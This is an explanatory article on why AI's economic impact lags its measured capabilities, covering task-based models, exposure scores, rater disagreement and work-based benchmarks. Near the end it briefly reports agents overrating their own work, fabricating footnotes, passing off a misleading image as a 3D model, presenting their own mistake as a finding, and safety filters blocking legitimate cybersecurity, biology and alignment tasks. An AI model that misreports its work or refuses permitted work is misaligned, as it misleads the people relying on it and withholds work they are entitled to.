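# What AI can do and what it is used for: why economic impact depends on the link between capabilities and real tasks

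## The gap between capability and use

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects output, wages and employment when people use it for work, but people often use it for much less than it can do. Economists who study its effects therefore measure capability and use separately. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic compared the two for large language models, the text- and code-writing programs behind chatbots such as its own Claude. By one widely used set of ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but recorded use of Claude at work covered 33% of the tasks in those occupations.

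One would expect a small difference in those occupations, since the people in them know software well and programming is a main use of Claude. Part of the difference comes from how the two figures are measured. The 94% is based on judgements about what a model could do, while the 33% excludes all rival products and gives half credit for tasks that a person and the model do together. But surveys covering all products also find modest use. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 which of their tasks they regularly do with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Across the whole economy, they found no task for which more than 70% of the workers who do it use AI, and for most tasks the share was under 20%. Workers may not count AI features within other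 software, so these figures are a lower bound.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The habit of counting tasks is fairly recent. Growth models in the tradition of the economist Robert Solow's work in the 1950s treat labour as a single input that technology makes more productive, so they cannot explain why the same computers raised some people's pay and left others behind. The task view can, because it treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks and looks at how a technology acts on those tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) traces this view to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira and to later work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo.

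For each task, a firm compares the cost of using a worker with the cost of using a machine and picks the cheaper. As machines improve or fall in price, they take over tasks one at a time. Automating one task doesn't remove the need for the others, so a car factory that has automated its welding still needs someone or something to fit the brakes. A technology can therefore take over much of a job and change what the worker does without eliminating the job. Bank tellers, for example, moved from handling cash towards serving customers. A technology can also make a worker faster at a task without taking it over.

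To apply this to real occupations, researchers need a list of the tasks people do in them. For the United States, they usually use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that has data on 923 occupations. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements, about twenty per occupation, with ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency. O*NET classes a task as "core" if it has a relevance score of at least 67% and an average importance of at least 3 out of 5. Each statement in the *Task Statements* file belongs to exactly one occupation, but the database also groups the statements into some 2,000 broader activities that occupations share, so researchers can compare data analysis in marketing with data analysis in engineering.

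The ratings cover how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so any figure for a task's share of working time is an estimate.

A receptionist's job is an example of a bundle of tasks. Its entry in O*NET OnLine, the public website for the data, begins with answering and forwarding calls, greeting visitors and directing or escorting them, taking payments, and scheduling appointments. A language model with a telephone line and access to the diary could plausibly handle the calls and appointments, but it could not walk a visitor to the right office.

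### Capability, exposure, adoption and intensity

Capability is what a model can do when given a task and what it needs to complete it, such as files, instructions and access to the right software. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. High capability on one task does not make an occupation highly exposed. Anthropic gives the example of teachers, who count as less exposed than people who can do their whole job remotely because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. A model that graded homework flawlessly would hardly change teachers' exposure.

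Adoption is the share of workers or firms that use AI at all, for a given purpose or in a given period. It can be very low where exposure is high. Based on exposure and its relationship to use across occupations, Bick and colleagues would have expected 54% of receptionists and information clerks to use generative AI at work, but only 7.6% did. Use of AI for tasks judged infeasible is much rarer, at least in Anthropic's records, where raters had judged 97% of the observed tasks feasible. Feasibility looks close to a precondition for use, but it doesn't determine how much use will follow.

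Intensity of use is how often adopters use AI, or for how much of their work. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, a share that had risen since August 2024. But the average user's weekly hours with it at work had stayed flat since November 2024. Earlier adopters may still have increased their use, with lighter use by newcomers holding down the average.

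People can also use AI in an occupation without using it for most of the occupation's tasks. Google sorted nearly 15 million April 2026 interactions with its Gemini models by occupation and task. The trade publication TechInformed reported that only 3% of occupations showed Gemini activity in more than three-quarters of their tasks.

AI use can be much more intensive than this. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out longer jobs with little supervision) worked six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. An AI developer is not a typical employer, but the case is a useful high-end comparison. A survey that asks only whether people use AI may count workers at both Anthropic and an ordinary insurance office as adopters.

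### From use to time saved

These quantities multiply. For each task, take the four factors below, multiply them, and add up the results over all the tasks in the job:

Realised saving = sum over tasks of (share of working time) × (share of workers using AI on the task) × (share of occasions on which they use it) × (net time saved when they do)

Bick and colleagues use a shorter version with three factors: the task's share of all work, the share of workers who use AI for it, and the productivity gain among those workers. The last two factors separate how often people use AI from how much it helps when they do.

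The net time saving is what remains after subtracting the time spent writing instructions, reading the output and correcting it. This applies both to automation, where someone hands a task to AI to complete, and to augmentation, where they work on it together with AI. Reading alone can take a long time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

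In a hypothetical job, three tasks take 40%, 35% and 25% of working time, and AI can help with the first two, so exposure is 75%. If AI saves 30% of the time on each of those two tasks and every worker uses it on every occasion, the job takes 22.5% less time (0.75 × 0.30). If instead 40% of workers use AI on the first task and 10% on the second, and they do so on half the occasions, the average time saved across all workers falls to about 2.9% (0.30 × 0.5 × (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.10)).

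| Task (all figures invented) | Share of working time | Workers using AI on it | Occasions on which they use it | Net time saved | Saving over the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Checking invoices | 35% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Visiting clients | 25% | none | none | none | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | | about 2.9% |

The saving has dropped to roughly an eighth of what it was, with the same model and the same exposure. Suppose a better model comes out that could also help with client visits. Exposure rises to 100%, but the saving stays at 2.9% until somebody uses the model for those visits. The saving would double without any technical progress if the people who already use AI on the other two tasks used it every time instead of half the time.

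The 30% figure is somewhat generous. A September 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues puts productivity gains at 15–30% in field experiments, which test AI in real workplaces. If productivity means output per hour, a given piece of work takes about 13–23% less time. Models have improved a good deal since the review.

The formula holds the mix of tasks fixed, but firms may rearrange jobs once part of the work takes less time. It also counts every saved minute as useful. A time saving of 2.9% raises output by about 3% only if workers spend the freed time on more of the same work in the same proportions, and a task that still needs a person can delay the tasks that depend on it.

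### What a gap can mean

When use falls far below exposure, people may be missing out on something valuable, the model may be less capable than it was rated, or people may be right not to use it. A low usage percentage alone is consistent with all three explanations, and each calls for a different response.

In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker takes up AI for a task when the gain outweighs the barriers to using it. Some barriers come from the task, such as confidential data that managers do not want in an outside system, and others from the worker, who may lack the skills or practice. Use then falls short of exposure because the task's barriers are high, because the worker's are, or because whoever rated the task overestimated the gain. These explanations match the possible meanings of a gap only loosely, since a ban on entering confidential data may be prudent in one office and an outdated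 rule from 2023 in another.

Robots are the clearest case of a capable technology that employers have good reason not to use, because people usually cost less. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in the US economy, mostly in limited settings, but they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

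With software, the obstacle is more often law or responsibility than price. One example is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. The raters behind the 94% judged that a language model could at least double the speed of this task without any extra software. Anthropic agrees that a model could in theory speed it up, but had not seen Claude do it. The company's general reasons why use falls short include legal limits, the need for particular software, and steps where a person has to check the result. Whether caution over prescriptions is justified depends on how often the model errs and how much harm an error does, which usage figures don't measure.

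Some evidence suggests that the ratings overstate what the models can do. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, measured by the time a person would need, and that estimates of job exposure change once failures are taken into account. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, asking what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher than the share covered by Claude's usage records for their occupations, but lower than the share rated feasible. They were probably lower than the ratings partly because doing a task alone is a harder test than doubling the speed at which a person does it. The respondents were also unrepresentative, since about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, against 4% of the US workforce. The ratings refer to the language models of early 2023, so for current models they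 may be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

The main evidence that AI has unused potential, which OpenAI calls a "capability overhang", is that people who do the same tasks differ in how much they use it. If a model were bad at a task, most workers who do that task would not use it there. But Bick and colleagues found that the task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the worker together explain 44%. Some people use AI for much of what they do, and others in similar work hardly use it. This points to differences in habits, skills and beliefs, but also to employers, since these data would not distinguish a worker whose firm blocks the software from one who chooses not to use it.

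Even where AI could be useful, firms may have to change how they work to benefit from it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A firm that has bought subscriptions but not yet reorganised counts as an adopter, though it may have gained little.

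## How exposure scores are made

The 94% figure for computing and mathematical jobs is based on ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The team, from OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, went through the tasks in O*NET and estimated which of them a language model could speed up. Their exposure scores are now the most cited, and economists were still using them in employment studies in 2026.

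Each exposure score starts with a person or a language model reading a short description of a task and answering a question about it. The result depends on the wording of the question, who answers it and the calculations done on the answers. Some of these choices move tens of millions of workers into or out of the exposed group.

### The rating question

The rater pictures a worker of average skill who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The task counts as exposed if the model would at least halve the time it takes, with work of equal quality. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues say the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

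Every task gets one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example from the rating instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model would not halve the time, or quality would fall | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot alone would halve the time | Applying computing theory to new uses |
| E2 | A chatbot alone would not, but software that someone could build on it would | Prescribing medication for allergies |
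| E3 | The worker would also need a system that reads or creates images | Reading text from scanned pages |

The team merged E3 into E2 for its results. The instructions limit the model to about 2,000 words of input and to facts at least a year old, unless the worker supplies newer ones. A task that needs a lot of face-to-face contact gets E0.

Many of these ratings could have been different. Negotiating a contract is rated E2 because each side could give its view to a program that proposes a settlement, though many people would have to agree to negotiate that way. Prescribing for allergies is rated E2 because a person must still make the final decision, but authorising drug refills, which also carries legal responsibility, is rated E1.

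### From labels to a score

The human raters were the paper's authors, along with contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 shared activities, usually without knowing which occupation they were rating. O*NET files both cashing cheques in a casino and emailing an order confirmation under "Execute sales or other financial transactions", although only the casino task needs someone at a counter. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated all 19,265 tasks, with the occupation given for each. The team had adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its answers came closer to a sample of human labels, so the two sets of ratings agree partly because of that adjustment.

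The 81% agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters on whether a chatbot alone would halve the time a task takes (E1) is weaker than it looks, because each gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks. Two raters assigning E1 at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed much more closely about whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

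The team then turned the labels into three scores for each occupation:

α (alpha) = share of tasks with E1

β (beta) = share with E1 + half the share with E2

ζ (zeta) = share with E1 + the whole share with E2

Alpha, the lower bound, counts only tasks exposed to the chatbot alone. Zeta, the upper bound, also counts tasks that depend on the imagined software, as if all of it already existed. Beta, the team's preferred score, gives those tasks half weight to reflect the extra investment the software needs.

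Court reporters and simultaneous captioners have a short task list, so their score is easy to work out by hand. GPT-4's ratings gave them an alpha of 92.9% and a beta of 96.4%. Those two figures fit a list of 14 tasks, 13 with the label E1 and one with E2:

α = 13 ÷ 14 = 92.9%

β = (13 + 0.5) ÷ 14 = 96.4%

ζ = (13 + 1) ÷ 14 = 100%

The choice of score hardly matters for this occupation, but an occupation whose 14 tasks were all labeled E2 would get an alpha of 0%, a beta of 50% and a zeta of 100%.

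The calculation counts every task equally, but in most of their analyses Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O*NET classes as core twice the weight of the rest. If the 13 E1 tasks were core and the remaining one was not, beta would rise to 26.5 ÷ 27, or 98%. The team also tried weighting tasks by importance, which changed the results little overall, but they admit that ignoring importance produces some odd results. Barbers, for instance, are rated as fairly exposed, presumably because any paperwork on their list counts for as much as cutting hair.

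By beta, about 80% of US workers are in occupations where at least 10% of tasks are exposed, and about 19% are in occupations where at least half are. The human raters' exposure scores averaged 14% across occupations by alpha, 30% by beta and 46% by zeta. Exposure tends to rise with pay and is higher in occupations that need writing or programming. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashing and stonemasonry.

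The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces. When current and likely future software is included, the same set of ratings gives just over 46%, so a journalist could quote either number.

### Three older designs

Before 2023, researchers had built exposure scores for AI in general, and they began from different evidence.

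In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021), Felten, Raj and Seamans started with ten AI applications, such as speech recognition and image generation, in which researchers track progress with benchmarks (standard tests). Crowd workers judged how closely each application relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. O*NET records how much each occupation relies on each ability, so the three researchers could calculate each occupation's score without rating its tasks. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, they scaled the scores for 774 occupations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1 therefore means that an occupation's exposure is well above average, but the score doesn't measure the share of its tasks that AI could do.

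Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford University, scored occupations by how much the text of their tasks overlaps with the text of patents (*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, 2019). He drew 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. He first tested the method on software and industrial robots, and found that occupations with high scores had gone on to lose jobs and pay. None of the other designs here began with such a historical test. However, a patented invention may not work well or reach the market.

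Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, came closest to the later approach, since they also rated work activities. They assessed how suitable each activity was for machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in data. According to the Hoover Institution, their raters answered 23 questions about each of 2,059 activities on a scale from 1 to 5. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues concluded that most occupations contain some suitable tasks, that few occupations could be automated completely, and that firms would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit.

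These designs can rate the same occupation very differently. Animal scientists are among the five lowest-scoring occupations in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' published table, but Eloundou and colleagues' human raters put them among the top five, with an alpha of 67% and a beta of 78%. The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Breeding and feeding research may offer few well-defined prediction problems for machine learning, while a chatbot can help with much of a scientist's reading and writing.

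The same method can give very different scores for different kinds of AI. When Felten and his co-authors later updated their scores, telemarketers were the most exposed to language modelling and interior designers the most exposed to image generation.

A study's findings can also depend on which score it uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) analysed US job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 with all three older scores. Workplaces that scored high on the Felten measure advertised more AI jobs and cut other hiring. The results with Webb's measure were mostly similar, but with the suitability score these patterns were much weaker or absent.

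It is also unclear how much exposure scores measure AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found that the Felten scores and GPT-4's ratings largely reflect how much thinking, as opposed to physical work, an occupation involves. Webb's scores do not have this problem. If Rai is right, when a study finds falling employment in "exposed" occupations, the cause may be something that affects office work in general, such as a change in interest rates or remote working.

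### What a score leaves out

In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise exposure measures for ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely AI adoption is and how quickly it happens.

Exposure scores most obviously leave out cost. A task gets the same E2 rating whether the necessary software would cost a firm a thousand dollars or ten million. The scores also account for rules and customs inconsistently. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the human raters tended to disagree about tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight, so a legal barrier might lower a task's rating in one case but not in another. Raters also don't consider whether the worker wants the help, though a teacher may prefer to write her own comments on an essay even if a model would be quicker.

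The scores also don't distinguish between speeding up a task and replacing the person who does it. Suppose a model halves the time that analysts need to write a report. Their employer could ask for twice as many reports or keep half as many analysts, depending largely on how many more reports customers would buy at a lower price. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this, but readers can easily take "exposed" to mean "replaced".

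A task counts as exposed only if AI at least halves the time it takes. A job in which AI saves 40% of the time on every task therefore scores zero, while one in which it saves 50% scores 100%. Improving the quality of work without saving time does not raise the score. The average time savings in the field experiments mentioned earlier, about 13–23%, would not reach the threshold if they applied evenly to every task. This makes exposure scores a poor basis for calculating time saved, although researchers sometimes use them that way.

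Some parts of a job never get a rating because they are missing from the task list. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) give as examples knowledge that workers cannot easily put into words, relationships, and whatever connects one task to the next. They add that O*NET has no separate category for people who label data for AI companies, many of whom are outside the United States.

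### How much depends on the rater

Using a language model as the rater is cheap, and most later studies have used GPT-4's ratings rather than the human ones. But different models rate the same jobs' exposure differently.

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine language models from three companies rate the same 44 tasks in each of 25 British occupation groups. They combined the ratings with survey answers from 5,784 workers about how important each task was in their jobs. All nine models had the same main instructions, which set the time threshold at a quarter instead of half. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

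The models agreed better about which jobs were more exposed than others. Correlations between their rankings ran from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Repeating the exercise with the same model and instructions changed the order little, and small changes in wording changed it somewhat more. Switching between versions of Google's models changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. Averaging all nine raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for a single rater to 0.96. Henseke and colleagues therefore use only rankings in their analysis, which seems right. But averaging can't remove errors that all nine share, and they may well share some, since they presumably learned from much the same public writing about AI and jobs.

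Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found worse agreement in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, which gave the original 2023 instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest model's average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest's. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 14% of the average job's tasks as exposed and another rated 51%, and that the models' rankings of jobs barely correlated. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* gives economists' exposure scores as 10% from GPT-4, just over 50% from GPT-5 and 80% from Claude.

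Different instructions probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. When Henseke and colleagues gave one of their models the original 2023 rating instructions (the rubric), the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's answers to their own version, which is lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models. The original rubric requires a single label for each task, whereas theirs let the model spread its answer over all four. A vague task such as "problem solving" fits badly under one label, so a model that has to pick one may do so almost arbitrarily.

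Models seem to agree more when the question is narrow and clear. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three recent models scored how well AI could learn each task through trial, error and reward, after setting aside tasks that physical demands rule out. Their rankings of occupations correlated at 0.96 to 0.97, and their average scores ranged from 29.0 to 33.1 out of 100. This agreement doesn't validate the 2023 scores, which answered a different question about halving the time a task takes.

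The disagreement also affects findings about jobs. Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of exposure on employment across US counties, and the result changed from a significant fall to an insignificant rise depending on which model rated exposure. Henseke and colleagues had one finding that held for every rater, a narrowing pay gap between more and less exposed occupations after 2022, though the trend had begun before ChatGPT. Their estimates for job vacancies differed between raters. After they allowed for remote working, the scores from seven raters gave a significant rise and those from two gave a small fall.

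### Credit for software that does not exist yet

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the half weight on tool-dependent tasks. They kept GPT-4's 2023 ratings unchanged, varied the weight on tasks labeled E2 and E3 from 0 to 1, and counted workers as exposed if their occupation scored above 0.5. They repeated this with new ratings from seven open models, which anyone can download and run.

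| Weight on tool-dependent tasks | Exposed US workers, 2023 ratings | Exposed US workers, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (chatbot alone) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 (all software counts) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 ratings, the number of workers counted as exposed varies more than thirteenfold depending on the weight given to tool-dependent tasks. The weight matters this much because GPT-4 put 41% of all tasks in that group. The newer models put only 12–24% there, so their counts depend less on the weight.

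Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot settle what weight to give tool-dependent exposure, because the weight expresses how much an unrealised possibility ought to count today. Henseke and colleagues estimated the weight from workers' reports of using AI and got about a third in most of their models. Their estimate measures how strongly tool-dependent exposure is associated with AI use, not how much of it should count as exposure. They also found that changing the weight made almost no difference to how well the scores predicted who uses AI.

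The weight has little effect on a rough ranking of occupations, provided it isn't set close to zero, but it greatly affects who qualifies if a government offers retraining to everyone above a cut-off. A figure such as "tens of millions of exposed workers" depends largely on the weight and the cut-off, so readers need both to interpret it.

The count also depends on what the raters are given. Mouchel and colleagues ran their models once with the task description alone, then again with news and research passages, data on working conditions, and an instruction to split the task into steps and label it by the step that takes most of the time. At the usual weight, these additions cut the number of workers counted as exposed from 69.0 million to 39.0 million.

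### Scores that age

The 2023 ratings are based on a model that could process about 2,000 words at a time and had no recent information. GPT-4's ability to interpret images did not count towards alpha. Lund and colleagues estimate that leading models had improved by about 26% since the 2023 ratings on an index that combines many tests. This figure cannot be converted into a number of tasks, but it gives a sense of how much models have changed while the scores stayed fixed.

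Several of the programs raters had to imagine in 2023 are now ordinary products. The original instructions gave E2 to tasks that needed software for summarising long documents or fetching current facts from the internet. In Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 version, the basic system already browses the web and works in office software, so tasks that need only those abilities get E1. Six of their seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. In a version of their index adjusted towards actual use of Claude, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89.

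Scores for other occupations fell. Court reporters went from 0.96 in the worked example to 0.21, and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. The paediatricians' score probably fell because GPT-4 had given too much weight to the parts of the job that a model could speed up, not because AI had become worse at helping them. Most of a paediatrician's time goes on other work. The 2023 scores are therefore too low for some kinds of work and too high for others, so adding a fixed amount to each would not correct them.

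The old scores are mostly too high as estimates of actual use. Any credit beta gives an E2 task depends on additional software that may not exist, and none of the three scores accounts for whether anyone has bought or opened that software. The same score can understate what current models can do and still greatly overstate what workers do with them.

Rerunning the old instructions with a new model isn't a reliable way to update exposure scores. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compares eight models and finds that the older ones scored tasks about 0.1 lower than the newer ones. The newer models may have better information about what AI can do, or they may only tend to give higher scores. Another possible explanation, from Henseke and colleagues, is that recent models were trained on text describing how people already use AI, so their scores partly reflect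 how widely it is used instead of what it can do. Mouchel and colleagues plan to publish dated versions of their index and keep the old ones, so that researchers can compare them task by task. These comparisons will show changes in the technology most clearly if the raters and instructions stay the same, but the instructions have to change whenever the AI systems they describe change.

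## From test scores to real work

Exposure scores depend on someone's estimate of what a model could do. Researchers can also test this directly by giving a model tasks, grading the results and reporting how often it succeeds. But a high score can overstate what the model would deliver in a job, because the test's designer has already done part of the work by choosing the task, stating the goal, gathering the files and deciding what a good answer looks like.

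Suppose a test requires a model to summarise a month's sales from a spreadsheet. An employee with the same assignment would have to know that a colleague keeps the returns in a separate file, that the director reads only the first page, and that last month's total was wrong. Usually nobody writes these things down. The employee would also have to notice if the summary was wrong, since there is no grader.

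METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured this difference for software in March 2026. It asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks. The maintainers would have rejected about half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may be lower now. But automatic checks cover only the cases someone thought to test, and maintainers also care how well the code is written and what else it might break.

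Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give further reasons why scores run ahead of economic effects. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

### Tests built from paid work

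Some newer tests use the kind of work that people are paid to do. For one of the best known, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. The model gets a written request, often with reference files, and returns a document, spreadsheet or similar product. Professionals from the same occupation then compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work or call it a tie.

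At the launch in autumn 2025, the best model scored just under 48%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so at 83% graders still preferred the expert's work in 17% of comparisons. Losing over a slightly clumsier slide deck also counts the same as losing over a serious accounting error.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) noted that AI's economic effects remained muted even after GPT-5.2 matched the experts. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and employs Hong and her co-authors, attributes this to the need for clean, self-contained tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that models did better when given more context fits that explanation, since it means that part of a GDPval score reflects how thoroughly an expert briefed the model. In an office, someone has to write that briefing, and often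 the person who could write it could do the task in about the same time.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 complete freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. They came from 358 verified freelancers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The fields include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with the stone changed from an emerald cut to a marquise cut, plus realistic pictures in two colours of gold.

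Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

| Results published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
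| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had matched or beaten experts in 83% of GDPval comparisons.

Some of the rise comes from a better setup for the agents. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent in the July round had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client, and the first kept revising until this critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, and reports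 that it improved results. A firm that wanted the same success rate would have to build something similar.

The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge ranked the models in almost the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Checking a design requires opening it in the right software and examining it, which is what agents are worst at. For one bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and untextured. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed this. Any test that relies on automatic grading may also overstate the newest models' performance.

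How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, at least outside software. In software, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in its usage records. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success does not fall with the time the freelancer needed. Agents can take minutes to finish some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

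The index still leaves out much of what an employee does, because a client who hires a stranger online has already separated out a piece of work that an outsider can do from a brief and some files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

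In other respects, the index may understate what AI can do for a typical office. It includes a lot of 3D, video and audio work, which requires agents to operate graphical software. It also gives no partial credit, so a floor plan that needs ten minutes of correction fails just like a useless one.

Test scores depend as much on how hard the designers make the test as on the models. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, built its GDPx test from 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. When it launched in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. A customer whose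 request is blocked gets nothing, even if the model could have done the work, so the paper also ranks the models without those fields.

### Holding AI to a staff standard

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three of his own work tasks, and they failed all three. Claude rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, and the site ran, but many of its predictions differed widely from the original's. Claude also wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and Epoch's website, which takes a person about two hours of tedious clicking. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes.

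In October, Hong and colleagues turned this into a regular test. They gave six models 11 tasks and marked the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

A score of 65% sounds like a decent draft, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results had an employee submitted them. A simple calculation shows how far such a score can be from finished work. If a task has n requirements and the model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, then

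Probability of meeting them all = pⁿ

If a task has ten independent, equally hard requirements, a model that meets 65% of requirements on average will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it will do so 14% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Small gains near the top therefore produce much more finished work, which may help explain why the Remote Labor Index stayed in single digits for months and then rose so fast. Real requirements differ in difficulty and are not independent, though. Hong and colleagues suspect that models score their points on the easier ones, and a model that always misses the same hard requirement never finishes the task, even if its average is high.

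Most of the reported failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while Epoch's own designer drew a clean, simple chart. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal is clear.

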